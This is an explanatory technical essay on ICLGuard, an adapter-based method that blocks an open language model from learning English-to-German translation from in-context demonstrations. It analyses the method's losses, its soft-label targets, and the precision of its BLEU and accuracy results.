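# Stopping an open language model from learning a chosen generative task from examples in the prompt

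## Learning a task from examples, and what blocking it means

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. In-context learning is the model's ability to do a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) named this ability and showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic this way without separate training for each task.

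Learning from examples in the prompt is convenient for users but is a problem for whoever is responsible for the model. An owner who publishes open weights, which anyone can download, run and change, also lets people use the model for tasks the owner never considered. *ICLGuard* (Si, Backes and Zhang, 2024) proposes a method of the same name for blocking one such task. It attaches a small trained module to a model so that prompts with examples of the chosen task produce wrong answers, while other abilities stay as they were. Most of the paper's experiments involve sorting sentences into categories, but one involves translation from English to German, which is a generative task because the answer is free text.

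### Demonstrations and two kinds of answer

Each worked example in the prompt is a demonstration: an input together with the right output. A prompt with an instruction and no demonstrations is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. Here is a few-shot translation prompt with two demonstrations:

```
The house is small. Output: Das Haus ist klein.
I am reading a book. Output: Ich lese ein Buch.
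The dog is asleep. Output:
```

And here is a few-shot prompt for sentiment, the task of judging whether a text is favourable:

```
Profits rose sharply this year. Label: positive
The company will close two plants. Label: negative
Sales fell in the third quarter. Label:
```

Neither prompt names its task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Examples also help when the prompt includes an instruction. On English-to-German translation, Brown and colleagues measured a BLEU score (a 0–100 scale explained below) of 24.6 for GPT-3 with an instruction alone, 26.2 with one demonstration and 29.7 with 64. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. The score without demonstrations suggests that most of the translation skill is already in the weights, and that the demonstrations mainly select it and set the format.

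The two prompts call for different kinds of output. In the sentiment case the user needs only the model's probabilities for the next token, and only for a few candidates. Si and colleagues write the prediction as

$$\operatorname{argmax}_{y \in C} P(y \mid d, x_{test})$$

where *d* stands for the demonstrations, *x* for the new input and *C* for the short list of permitted labels. Their main test model, LLaMA-13B, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but the choice between "positive" and "negative" depends on two of them. Distort those two numbers and the classifier fails.

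A translation is a sequence, and its probability is a product over all its tokens:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid d, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid d, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text before it picks the next. Many sequences are acceptable, and they can begin with different words, so there is no short list of tokens to suppress. The owner also needs a way to score free text to find out whether the block works.

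### Why block a task, and why not filter the data

Si and colleagues give several reasons to block a task. An owner's policy might forbid sentiment analysis of a particular political group's tweets. Someone might demand that the model stop processing copyrighted or sensitive material, or teenagers might use it on adult content. Their example of a generative task worth blocking is writing propaganda. Translation is a harmless substitute that is easy to score because reference translations exist. A result on translation may not carry over to propaganda, because propaganda has no reference text and no comparably fixed relation between input and output.

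An owner could instead leave the relevant text out of the training data. Si and colleagues object that it is unclear what to leave out, because neither in-context learning nor the data that users bring to it was part of the training objective. They are right about the objective, since Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a single one, "not customized or designed for any task in particular". Filters can also miss text. Brown and colleagues note that OpenAI filtered the training text of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, down to English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained and the model could still translate between the two languages to some extent.

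For translation, though, newer evidence is more favorable to filtering. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 1.35 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents that mix two languages, which made up 2.8% of the English–German corpus. Without them, English-to-German BLEU with five demonstrations fell from 16.2 to 5.0. Restoring only the parallel documents, which give the same passage in both languages and account for a tenth of the mixed ones, raised the score to 17.0. A web page with each paragraph in two languages looks much like a translation prompt with demonstrations, so the training data may have contained unintended practice for this task.

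Filtering is still a poor fit for the owner's problem. It cannot fix an existing model, and each of these small models took about 6,144 GPU-hours to train. Filtering also left some ability intact and was imprecise, since German-to-English translation fell too, from 24.6 to 14.5.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training) meant to restore the knowledge, but they could still use the same information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to learn from the prompt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information but considers it safer than the safeguards developers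 now add after training. ICLGuard is also added after training.

### What counts as success

Si and colleagues set three requirements for a guarded model, meaning the original model with the trained block attached:

1. Given demonstrations of the target task, it should produce incorrect probabilities for the possible labels.
2. Given demonstrations of anything else, its label probabilities should equal or resemble those of the original model.
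3. On ordinary prompts, without demonstrations, it should behave much like the original model.

The wording fits classification, but a translation has no label set, so for a generative task the first requirement has to become something like "the output is a bad translation". Under the third requirement, "Translate this sentence into German" counts as an ordinary prompt, so a guarded model that met the requirement exactly would still translate whenever a user simply asked. This aim is narrower than most people would expect if told that an owner had blocked translation, and it is easy to confuse with two other aims.

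Blocking learning from examples means that demonstrations of the task no longer help the model perform it, whether or not the skill remains in the weights. Removing the skill means that the model cannot translate, however the user asks. Researchers call this removal unlearning, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the usual standard, that the altered model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the data in question. Refusal means that the model declines the request, or that a filter outside the model blocks the question or the answer. It leaves the skill and the effect of demonstrations on it unchanged. An owner can run such a filter on its own servers but cannot impose it on people who have downloaded the weights.

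Achieving one of these goals does not achieve the others. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even a model that has perfectly unlearned something can still be taught it through the prompt. For example, if a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model that must still reason about cats and zebras, the model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", and a user can define a tiger from these in one line. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not test it experimentally. It also applies better to a concept that can be defined in a sentence than to German, whose vocabulary and grammar will not fit into sixteen sentence pairs.

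Conversely, a model that fails to translate from demonstrations may still translate from an instruction. A translation score near zero does not show which goal the owner has reached, because a refusal, nonsense and an untranslated copy of the English all have almost no overlap with the German reference.

### Origin in image recognition

The idea of making a model fail on chosen data comes from work on images. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers not to carry over to data from new sources, the opposite of what researchers generally want. In one experiment, a network learned to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but had to fail on USPS, a collection of digits scanned from envelopes. With ordinary training on MNIST, it read 98.9% of MNIST digits and 86.4% of USPS digits correctly. With non-transferable learning, it read 97.9%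 of MNIST digits and 14.5% of USPS digits correctly, the latter close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The core of the training objective is a subtraction:

$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot L_A)$$

Here $L_S$ is the error on the data where the model should work, and $L_A$ is the error on the data where it should fail. Training minimizes the total, which lowers $L_S$ and raises $L_A$. The cap $\beta$ limits how much raising $L_A$ can reduce the total, so that training doesn't sacrifice accuracy on the digits the network should read. The full version adds a term that makes the network's internal representations of the two datasets more different.

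Wang and colleagues also coined the term "applicability authorization" for control over which data a model works on, rather than who may use it. They demonstrated it by putting a faint patch of pixels on approved images and training networks to work only on those. Their MNIST network classified 98.5% of patched digits correctly and 11.6% of unpatched ones.

Si and colleagues adopted the term but reversed the rule. The earlier work makes a model fail on everything except chosen data, whereas ICLGuard makes it fail only on chosen data. This contrast fits the patched networks better than the first experiment, in which the model was meant to fail on a known dataset, USPS. Forbidding chosen data is probably the only workable approach for a general language model, because nobody can list in advance everything that users may legitimately do with it. The drawback is that the owner must use a limited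 sample of text to preserve the model's performance on an unlimited range of other data. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), includes ICLGuard in this family of methods, most of which deal with image classification.

### The tools: LoRA, soft labels, perplexity and BLEU

ICLGuard leaves the original weights frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights. It mainly uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer of a language model multiplies its input *x* by a large weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

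$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

$W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small. *B* starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. The adapter multiplies the added term by a constant divided by the rank. Si and colleagues set the constant to 32 and the rank to 8, which gives a factor of 4.

An adapter has $r(d + k)$ weights per matrix. The 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3, a fair guide to the size of LLaMA-13B, has 40 layers with a width of 5,140. At rank 8, adapting one square matrix adds 8 × (5,140 + 5,140) = 82,240 weights. Adapting three matrices in each layer adds about 9.9 million, or 0.08% of the model, so an owner can train a separate adapter for each request. As Hu and colleagues point out, one can add *BA* into $W_0$ so that the model runs no slower, and subtract it again later. This helps an owner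 change policy, but it equally helps a user remove the block if that user has the adapter or the original weights.

Training also needs a target for the model's output. An ordinary "hard" label puts all the probability on one correct token. A soft label is a whole distribution over tokens, for instance 0.70 for "positive", 0.20 for "negative" and 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target distribution $\hat{y}$ and the model's own distribution *P*:

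$$-\sum_{i} \hat{y}_i \log P_i$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. A soft label taken from the original model trains the guarded model to stay close to its old behaviour in detail, and an owner can edit single entries in the label to change only part of that behaviour.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text of *n* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

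Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model predicted as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but it depends heavily on the text. Si and colleagues report 11.25 for the unmodified LLaMA-13B on news articles and 405 on sentences from film reviews. A block is therefore judged by the change in perplexity. Their printed formula subtracts the guarded model's perplexity from the original's, but their reported results use the reverse subtraction, so a positive change means that the guarded model predicts worse.

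BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, one computes the fraction of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, $p_1$ to $p_4$, and then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - \ell_{ref}/\ell_{out}}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $\ell_{ref}$ and $\ell_{out}$ are the lengths of reference and output in words. The exponential penalises outputs that are too short. Take the reference "der Hund schläft heute im kleinen Garten" (the dog is sleeping in the small garden today) and the output "der Hund schläft heute im Garten", which drops "small". All 6 single words match, as do 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 quadruples. The product of the fractions is 0.4 and its fourth root 0.795. The output has six words against seven, for a penalty of 0.846, and the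 score is 67.3.

The sentence "heute schläft der Hund im kleinen Garten" is correct German with the same meaning as the reference, but no run of four words matches, so its score is 0. Pooling the counts over many sentences reduces this problem, so BLEU is more informative for a whole test set than for one sentence. Even then, a low score can have several causes. In the filtered English–German model of Shao and colleagues, only 43.6% of sampled outputs were in German at all, and most of the rest repeated the English.

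## Training the block: data, altered targets and three losses

Si and colleagues' method, ICLGuard, requires only the original model, a plain prompt template and 100 items of the target task, which the owner might get from usage logs or from whoever requested the block. The rest of the training material comes from the original model. They designed ICLGuard for classification and changed one step for translation, so it is easiest to start with their main test case, classifying sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral.

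### The shadow dataset

The owner first needs prompts like the ones the block should catch. To make them, the owner draws 16 of the 100 items, puts the correct label after each and joins them into one set of demonstrations, repeating this until there are 40 different sets. The owner then places each set in front of each of the 100 items, which gives 40 × 100 = 4,000 prompts that end where the last item's label should come. These prompts and the altered answers described next form the shadow dataset.

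Each sentence appears after 40 different sets of demonstrations, so the adapter can't do well just by fitting particular prompts. Taken literally, the recipe also allows an item to serve as its own demonstration. With 40 sets of 16 items, this happens in 640 prompts, where the new sentence has already appeared with its label. This is probably harmless, since the training target suppresses the right answer anyway.

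### The altered target

The obvious way to teach wrong answers is to attach a wrong label to each prompt. Si and colleagues advise against this because a hard label overshoots. If the target is "negative" with probability 1, training pushes the other 31,999 tokens in LLaMA-13B's vocabulary towards 0, although the owner has no objection to most of them. Instead, they take the original model's distribution for the next token and set only the label tokens to zero:

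$$\hat{y}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in C \\ P_i & \text{if } i \notin C \end{cases}$$

Here *C* is again the list of labels and $P_i$ is the original model's probability for token *i*. Suppose that at the end of one shadow prompt the original model considers only five tokens:

| Next token | Original model | Labels set to zero | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
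| negative | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| newline | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Si and colleagues define the zeroing but not the last column. The numbers left after zeroing add up to 0.20, which is not a probability distribution. Rescaling them is the natural repair, but it is an assumption about the method. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, spell the step out for a similar method that makes a model forget unwanted code. A language model first computes an unbounded score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

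$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Jiang and colleagues replace the unwanted token's logit with minus infinity and apply softmax again. This sets the token's probability to 0 and scales up the other tokens' probabilities by the same factor so that they sum to 1.

Before training, the guarded model still predicts exactly what the original does. Its cross-entropy with the rescaled target is

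$$-0.75 \ln 0.15 - 0.25 \ln 0.05 \approx 2.17 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A perfect match with the target would bring this down to

$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.56 \text{ nats}$$

and no lower. The difference, 1.61, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In this construction it always equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to everything except the labels, here −ln 0.20.

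The floor of 0.56 gives training a natural stopping point. Wang and colleagues' image classifiers learned to fail by increasing their error on the forbidden data, which can continue indefinitely, so that method needed a cap. A fixed target needs no cap because training finishes when the model reaches it. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) make this argument for unlearning in *UNDIAL* and show the difference on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights. At the strongest setting of gradient ascent, which increases the error on text the model should forget, a quality score for generated text fell from 0.718 to 0.004 and the output was almost pure repetition. With a fixed, edited target, the score fell to 0.450, and tripling the strength of the edit lowered it only slightly further, to 0.437.

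If Si and colleagues' code skips the rescaling, the best answer is still 0.75 and 0.25, because multiplying every entry of the target by one number just multiplies the loss by that number. But each prompt would count for a different amount. This one would count for 0.20 of its rescaled weight, and a prompt where the original model put 99% of its probability on the labels would count for only 0.01. The block would then train least on the prompts the model classifies most confidently, when it seems it should train most on them.

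Rescaling also causes a problem on those confident prompts, because the whole target then comes from the remaining 1% of the distribution, where differences between token probabilities mean very little. Jiang and colleagues warn that removing a token can inflate unlikely ones. They therefore keep only the most likely remaining tokens that together hold 80% of the probability, a filter that ICLGuard lacks.

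A more serious weakness is that the altered target does not rank the labels, while a user classifies by comparing them with one another. Suppose training ends with 0.744 for "the", 0.248 for the newline, 0.005 for "positive", 0.002 for "negative" and 0.001 for "neutral". The cross-entropy is 0.570, almost at the floor, yet a user who picks the most likely label still gets "positive". Si and colleagues expect all the labels to end up equally likely, and training should move them in that direction. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability minus its target, so training pushes the most likely label down hardest and the labels draw closer together. Narrowing the gaps does not change which label is largest, so something else must scramble the order, presumably side effects of using one small adapter for thousands of prompts. The order did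 get scrambled in the experiment, where accuracy on the financial news fell from 80% to 31%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

It is also unclear whether soft targets do less unintended damage than hard ones. Si and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on wrong hard labels, which is fairly compared with their soft-label loss alone, without the protective losses described below. Hard labels raised perplexity on plain financial sentences by 608, and soft labels raised it by 24. But accuracy at classifying questions, a task neither version was meant to affect, was 59% after hard labels and 32% after soft ones. On these figures, the soft target protects ordinary text prediction, but other in-context learning needs separate protection.

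### Surrogate data for everything else

To cover everything the model should go on doing, Si and colleagues sample 100 texts at random from the original model. They build another 4,000 prompts from these as before, putting 40 sets of 16 demonstrations in front of each text. The sampled texts have no correct labels, so they assign each one a random label. The target is the original model's unaltered next-token distribution.

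The labels can be random because the training target is whatever the original model would have predicted, not a correct answer. But demonstrations with random labels contain no rule to learn, so this data protects real in-context learning only indirectly, by training the model to keep its old behaviour on prompts of the same format. The sampled text can also resemble the target data, and the two halves of the training then conflict.

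A separate set of 100 plain texts, with no demonstrations, stands in for ordinary prompts.

Later work supports the general idea of using a model's own output to limit where a trained behaviour appears. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to behave in a new way under one prompt prefix without that behaviour spreading to other prompts. One remedy adds to the training loss the KL divergence between the frozen initial model and the trained model under a reference prefix. Another samples responses from the initial model and mixes them into the training data. Both reduced the spread, and the trained behaviour mostly stayed as strong or grew stronger under its intended prefix. ICLGuard combines elements of both, since its text comes from the model and its target is the model's whole distribution.

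### Three losses

ICLGuard has a loss for each of its three requirements. Write $P_\phi$ for the guarded model's distribution, where $\phi$ stands for the adapter's weights. The disable loss covers the shadow prompts, with their altered targets:

$$L_D = -\sum_i \hat{y}_i \log P_\phi(i \mid z_{shadow})$$

The maintenance loss has the same form, but it uses surrogate prompts *z* and the original model's unaltered distribution *y*:

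$$L_M = -\sum_i y_i \log P_\phi(i \mid z_{surrogate})$$

The utility loss compares the two models on a plain text *x*:

$$L_U = \lVert h'(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

Training minimises the sum $L = L_D + L_M + L_U$. Si and colleagues write the first two losses as log-likelihoods, which should be maximised, and the third as a distance, which should be minimised, so minimising the sum as printed would drive the model away from its targets. The formulas above instead follow their description of the procedure, which refers to cross-entropy, which has the opposite sign to log-likelihood.

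A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. To compute the utility loss, ICLGuard runs the same text through the guarded and original models and takes the hidden states at every second layer. It scales each one to length 1 and joins them into one long vector per model, *h′* for the guarded model and *h* for the original. The loss is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Si and colleagues chose this loss over training on the plain texts with the usual next-token objective because they expected that objective to make the model overfit such a small sample. Matching hidden states gives the adapter far more numbers to reproduce per text than matching the next token would.

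Because the hidden states have length 1, only their directions matter. Two such vectors at an angle of about 8 degrees have a cosine of 0.99 and a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. In a model with 40 layers, a text of 30 tokens yields 20 × 30 = 600 hidden states. If each of them turns by 8 degrees, the utility loss is √(600 × 0.02) ≈ 3.5. This is more than the 1.61 nats that the disable loss can gain in the example above, so the utility loss heavily penalizes even a modest drift in the hidden states.

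Such comparisons matter because the three losses are added with equal weight although they measure different things. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form for unlearning methods as a forgetting loss plus λ times a retention loss, where λ sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. ICLGuard has no such setting, so the balance between its losses depends on incidental choices, such as the length of the plain texts and the number of layers compared. An owner with a different model might well need to add weights.

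Because the adapter starts with no effect, the utility loss is exactly 0 at first and the maintenance loss is at its minimum. Only the disable loss can fall at this stage, and the other two begin to counteract it once it has moved the adapter away from its starting point. Si and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this, since accuracy on question classification drops early and recovers after about five epochs (passes through the data).

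### The training loop

In outline, with the rescaling assumed:

```
freeze the original model and attach an adapter that has no effect yet

before training:
    for each of the 4,000 shadow prompts:
        target = original model's next-token probabilities
        set the label tokens to 0 and rescale the rest to sum to 1
    for each of the 4,000 surrogate prompts:
        target = original model's next-token probabilities

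for 20 epochs, in batches of 4:
    D = cross-entropy of guarded model with targets, on shadow prompts
    M = cross-entropy of guarded model with targets, on surrogate prompts
    U = distance between hidden states of both models, on plain texts
    change the adapter's weights slightly to reduce D + M + U

return the adapter
```

Si and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, a standard rule for updating weights, with a learning rate of 0.0001. To limit overfitting, they switch off a random 10% of the adapter's inputs at each training step (dropout). According to Hu and colleagues, changing LoRA's scaling constant, alpha, has roughly the same effect under Adam as changing the learning rate. Hu and colleagues set alpha to the first rank they tried, which would give a scaling factor (alpha divided by rank) of 1. ICLGuard uses an alpha of 32 and a rank of 8, which give a factor of 4.

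The number of updates is uncertain. One pass through 4,000 prompts in batches of 4 takes 1,000 updates, so 20 epochs would take 20,000. Taken literally, the published algorithm makes one update per epoch, or 20 in total. At this learning rate, 20 updates would move each weight by only about 0.002, so 20,000 is much more plausible. Si and colleagues also tried training for longer and saw no improvement.

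The targets come from the original model and never change during training. Jiang and colleagues recommend this because when they rebuilt the targets from the model in training, its output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. Vasilev and colleagues instead rebuild the targets at every step and report better results than methods with fixed targets. They argue that the model's own predictions become a better guide as unlearning proceeds. The two findings may be compatible, because Jiang and colleagues cut off the unlikely tokens each time they build a target, and Vasilev and colleagues do not. Repeating this cut would sharpen the distribution until one token remained. Fixed targets are the safer choice for ICLGuard, which zeroes several tokens at once.

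The adapter's position in the network might also matter. ICLGuard adapts three matrices in each layer's attention module, the part that lets one token draw on earlier ones. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens count, and the value matrix determines what information comes from them. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses a simplified form of attention mathematically and finds that fine-tuning all the attention weights can harm in-context learning, while changing only the value matrix preserves it. An adapter on the value matrices alone might therefore spare the tasks the owner wants to preserve, but it might also block the chosen task less effectively.

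Some evidence suggests that adapters are poor at preserving a model's other abilities. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget facts about fictitious authors, using its own predictions as targets, with selected tokens lowered and the rest unchanged. With a rank-16 adapter, the model forgot as well as it did with full fine-tuning, but its general performance ended about 8 points lower. The researchers suspect that holding the other predictions steady takes more freedom than a low-rank change allows. However, SHRED uses no separate data for preservation, so the result may not apply to ICLGuard, which has two losses for that purpose.

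### From labels to translations

Translation has no label list *C* to set to zero, so Si and colleagues change the shadow targets to suppress the first tokens of the reference German translation. They keep the rest of the procedure. The prompts contain 16 pairs of English and German sentences from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, in the template "sentence Output:", followed by a new English sentence. With demonstrations in the prompt, LLaMA-13B's BLEU score fell from 18.24 to 1.26.

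A drop of that size is surprising on the narrowest reading. For example, the reference translation of "The dog is sleeping in the small garden today" might be "Der Hund schläft heute im kleinen Garten", and the original model might give first-token probabilities of 0.60 to "Der", 0.25 to "Heute", 0.10 to "The" and 0.05 to "Im". "Heute" and "Im" can each open a correct translation with a different word order, while "The" begins a copy of the English. Zeroing "Der" and rescaling gives 0.625 for "Heute", 0.25 for "The" and 0.125 for "Im". A guarded model that matched this target perfectly would still open a correct translation three times out of four, compared with nine times out of ten before.

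Si and colleagues' wording, "the first tokens of each ground truth German translation", allows broader readings. They may have suppressed several tokens at the start of each reference, or pooled the opening tokens of all 100 references and suppressed the whole pool on every prompt. Pooling would more closely match the classification setup, where every target zeroes all the labels, not just the correct one. If the pool contained "Heute" and "Im" as well as "Der", only "The" would remain in the example, and the target would become a copy of the English. Once the output opens in English, the rest is more likely to be in English too. The adapter may also have generalised beyond its targets and stopped responding to translation demonstrations altogether. The published description is not detailed enough to tell which of these happened.

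The suppression itself is also ambiguous. For labels, Si and colleagues set the probability to 0, but for translations they write that they set the output *logit* to 0. A probability of 0 corresponds to a logit of minus infinity, while a logit of 0 is an ordinary value. Logits have no fixed zero point, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probabilities therefore show only how confident the model is in one token relative to another. *DUET* (2026), an unlearning method, trains on logits directly to avoid this limitation.

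In the example, the logits for "Der", "Heute", "The" and "Im" could be 9.5, 8.6, 7.7 and 7.0, or they could be −0.5, −1.4, −2.3 and −3.0. Both sets give the stated probabilities after rounding. Setting the logit of "Der" to 0 lowers its probability to almost zero with the first set but raises it with the second.

Other unlearning methods use two further rules. Dong and colleagues subtract a constant from the token's logit, which makes the token less likely but not impossible. Vasilev and colleagues choose the logit so that the token's probability equals one divided by the vocabulary size, as it would if every token were equally likely. The table applies all of these rules to "Der", using LLaMA-13B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for the last.

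| Change to "Der" in the target | Der | Heute | The | Im |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability set to 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Logit set to 0, logits from 9.5 to 7.0 | 0.0001 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Logit set to 0, logits from −0.5 to −3.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 3 subtracted from logit | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Probability set to 1/32,000 | 0.00003 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

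The translation score fell so far that the operation Si and colleagues actually used must have suppressed the tokens on most prompts. A rebuild is still safer setting the tokens' logits to minus infinity, or their probabilities to zero, because neither depends on the range of a particular model's logits.

None of these rules deals with "Heute". *SHRED* has a variant for removing paraphrases as well, which suppresses the unwanted token and the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Here it would remove "Der", "Heute" and "The" and leave "Im", which is another correct opening. With a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens would remain, but the rule still wouldn't separate good translations from bad ones. Jiang and colleagues instead suppress every token of the unwanted text, each in the context of the correct tokens before it. For the dog sentence, that would block "Hund"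 after "Der" and "schläft" after "Der Hund". It would also cover users who type the first German word themselves and let the model continue, which blocking only the opening tokens might not stop. But it covers only the reference translation, and Jiang and colleagues found that the damage to a model's other abilities grew with the length of the text it had to forget. Their method and *SHRED* both assume that the owner can list the unwanted texts, but no such list exists for translation, because every new English sentence has several new German translations.

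## The direct test: blocking English-to-German translation

Si and colleagues tested the translation version of ICLGuard on one model and one language pair. With 16 demonstrations in the bare "sentence Output:" template, the unguarded LLaMA-13B scored 18.24 BLEU on news sentences from the WMT19 conference data, and the guarded model scored 1.262.

The original model scored 7.17 when given only the instruction "Translate the sentence to German:" and no demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore raised its score by about 11 points. The guarded model with 16 demonstrations did much worse than the original with none.

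The other abilities they measured hardly changed:

| Test data | Accuracy from demonstrations, original | Accuracy, guarded | Perplexity on plain text, original | Perplexity, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP (financial sentiment) | 80% | 82% | 31.42 | 31.44 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93% | 94% | 405.0 | 405.4 |
| TREC (question type) | 70% | 70% | 51.92 | 52.14 |
| AGnews (news topic) | 90% | 89% | 11.25 | 11.25 |
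| Lambada (stories) | – | – | 27.64 | 27.64 |

Si and colleagues conclude that ICLGuard restricts unwanted generative tasks "while maintaining the model's capability for other tasks". The fall in BLEU is far too large to be due to chance. The claim about other tasks is broader than the evidence, which covers only four kinds of sentence labelling and the prediction of English text.

An ordinary user's 16 examples would probably have scored somewhat lower than 18.24, because Si and colleagues drew several sets of demonstrations for each dataset with different random seeds and kept the best-scoring one. They also computed BLEU with NLTK, a Python toolkit that expects text already split into words, and the score depends on how the text is split. This makes it risky to compare either score with another paper's BLEU, but the drop from 18.24 to 1.262 is meaningful because the same procedure presumably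 produced both numbers.

### How precise the accuracy figures are

Each classification test has 100 items, so one percentage point is one sentence. To see how far chance can move such a figure, treat each item as a coin toss that the model wins with probability θ, its true accuracy. A single toss scores 1 or 0 and has variance θ(1 − θ). The average of *N* independent tosses has that variance divided by *N*, and the square root is the standard error:

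$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}}$$

The standard error for an accuracy of 80% on 100 items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean, so the 95% margin of error is 7.8 points either way. It is 9.0 points at an accuracy of 70% and 4.7 points at 94%.

Even these margins are slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests to check intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, which stays reliable on small tests. For 80 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%.

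An owner needs to know whether guarding the model changed its accuracy. If both models answered the same 100 items, an unusually hard item lowers both scores, so much of the chance variation cancels. The uncertainty in the change then depends on how many answers flipped between right and wrong. On financial sentiment, the guarded model got two more items right than the original. If two wrong answers became right and no others changed, the standard error of the change is 1.4 percentage points. If ten wrong answers became right and eight right answers became wrong, the net change is the same but the standard error is 4.2 points, and a true loss of 6 points would be compatible with the result. Si and colleagues report only the totals, so a reader can't tell how many answers flipped.

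Averaging the four tests gives a more precise estimate, which is a gain of half a point. The margin of error on that average is about 5 points, even if one treats the eight paired accuracies as independent. The data therefore rule out an average loss of more than about 4.5 points, though accuracy on any one task could have fallen by more.

The perplexity figures are more precise in one sense, since every token contributes to them. The largest relative change is 0.4%, on TREC questions, meaning that the guarded model gives the average token about 0.4% less probability than the original does. But all five datasets are in English, and Si and colleagues report no perplexity for German text or for the WMT19 sentences. An adapter that made German words less likely, with or without demonstrations, could therefore pass every test in the table above.

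### What a BLEU score near 1 can hide

Si and colleagues print no examples of the guarded model's output. Some outputs that would score this low would hardly count as a successful block.

Suppose that 100 outputs of 20 words each contain 400 single words that match the references, 38 matching pairs, 9 triples and 2 quadruples. Pooled over the whole test, this gives

$$100 \cdot \left(\frac{400}{2000} \cdot \frac{38}{1900} \cdot \frac{9}{1800} \cdot \frac{2}{1700}\right)^{1/4} \approx 1.24$$

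Outputs that were not German at all might reach this, because names, numbers and punctuation often stay the same across languages.

Outputs that break off early could get the same score because of BLEU's length penalty. Assume that the original model's translations were long enough to avoid it, and that the guarded model translated just as accurately but stopped after 27.2% of the reference length. Its score would be

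$$18.24 \cdot e^{\,1 - 1/0.272} \approx 1.26$$

A user could probably recover the rest of such a translation by asking the model to continue.

The score can also depend on where Si and colleagues cut off each output, which they don't describe. Suppressing the first German tokens moves probability to other openings, such as a line break. If Si and colleagues cut each output at the first line break, as people often do with few-shot prompts, a model that skipped a line and then translated correctly would have scored 0.

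NLTK can also compute BLEU for each sentence, and a researcher can then average the scores. An average of 1.26 over 100 sentences could come from one perfect translation, one poor one and 98 failures. That would be a nearly complete block. Early stopping would instead affect every sentence a little differently and leave much of the skill accessible.

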